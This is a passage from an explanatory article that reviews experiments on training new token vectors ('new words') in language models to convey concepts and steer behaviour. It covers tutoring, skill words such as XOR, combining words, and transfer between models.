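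Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, made a more direct comparison using "recasting", a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. They replaced "recasting" with a new token in eight definitions and trained only its vector to help Llama 3.1 8B predict the text. They then asked the model to act as a language tutor:

| | New word | The word "recasting" | All eight definitions in the prompt |
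|---|---|---|---|
| Recast a sentence that had a mistake | 62% | 17% | 94% |
| Corrected a sentence that had no mistake | 54% | 70% | 90% |
| Asked a follow-up question, as instructed | 98% | not measured | 63% |

The definitions conveyed the technique more strongly, but the model then overused it and neglected its other instructions. The new word therefore had a practical advantage, though a shorter or better-written definition might have shared it.

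The same method stored new facts poorly. Sastre and Rosá trained a word on a 35-page article about a fictional "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model then treated the word as the name of a famous tower in that city, but it often invented names, dates and heights.

A word can also help a model more than a complete definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several models three examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 only if two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a written definition. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither helped. The two are equally easy to define, but "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text. An existing word may therefore work better than its definition because the model has often seen it used, and training on examples can give a new word a similar advantage.

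Examples in the prompt may be enough for stronger models. With ten examples, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on five of the seven concepts, compared with about 100% with the new words. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% with ten examples.

The original argument is mainly about concepts that belong to the model, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested one such case. They had Gemma rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for a recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, and it had often rated refusals lowest. Across 50 answers to each type of request, the ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" good and 3.2 for "extremely not" good. We would also need the ratings for the ordinary word "good" to tell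 whether the new word captured anything it misses.

### Combining new words

If new words are to work like a language, they must combine. Hewitt and colleagues trained three together: ~short, ~numerical (more digits) and ~likely. The last refers to answers that a Gemini model finds more probable than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. The table shows how often the answers had each property:

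| Words in the request | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ~short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| ~numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| ~likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| ~short, ~numerical | 40% | 89% | 55% |
| ~short, ~likely | 66% | 15% | 74% |
| ~numerical, ~likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |
| All three | 39% | 47% | 67% |

When likely answers were the only goal, using five examples in the prompt instead of the new word produced them only 28% of the time, so ~likely was clearly useful. It may largely mean "short", though, because ~short produced likely answers slightly more often than ~likely did. But adding ~likely to the other two words raised the share of likely answers from 55% to 67% while hardly changing the share of short ones, so it must also have another effect, perhaps reducing the number of digits.

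Words trained separately worked less reliably in combination. Requests for two at once closed 52% of the gap on average when training had used a single phrasing, and 76% after longer training with varied phrasings. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B with a word for short answers and one for child-friendly answers. When the two words were used together, the share of the gap closed fell from 95.5% to 84.5% for short answers and from 69.2% to 23.4% for child-friendly answers. Ordinary written instructions, given one at a time, closed 94.8% and 85.7% respectively, so the new words offered little advantage in this experiment.

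Berthon and colleagues had more success with separately trained words for skills. Every training example required the new skill, usually together with others the model already had. This may have led the word's vector to represent a reusable part instead of one fixed task.

### What a person gains, and where it works

A new word gives users a short way to call up a behaviour that the model learned from examples. They can combine the word with others or leave it out. The word doesn't tell them what the behaviour is, so they have to look at how the model responds to it or test the model's own description of it. The same is true of any unfamiliar word, except that a new word has no community of speakers who can correct a wrong definition.

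The vector is also tied to one model's space. A written synonym such as "lack" can go into any prompt, but a learned vector fits only models whose input vectors have the same length, and its coordinates may mean something else in another model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested its vectors in a newer model from the same family, where they raised average detection from 9.9 to 10.7 on a 100-point scale. The vectors had reached 14.7 in the original model, so they kept about 17% of that advantage, and they made results worse on 7 of the 20 datasets.

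A written description did not transfer better than the learned vectors. The researchers had the original model describe the objects it was looking for while using the vectors, then condensed the descriptions into a prompt. In the newer model, the vectors beat this prompt on 18 of the 20 datasets. But the prompt may have been a poor translation of the vectors. In the original model, prompts produced this way scored 12.5, and prompts produced by the same procedure without the vectors scored 12.2, so very little of the information in the vectors seems to have reached the text.
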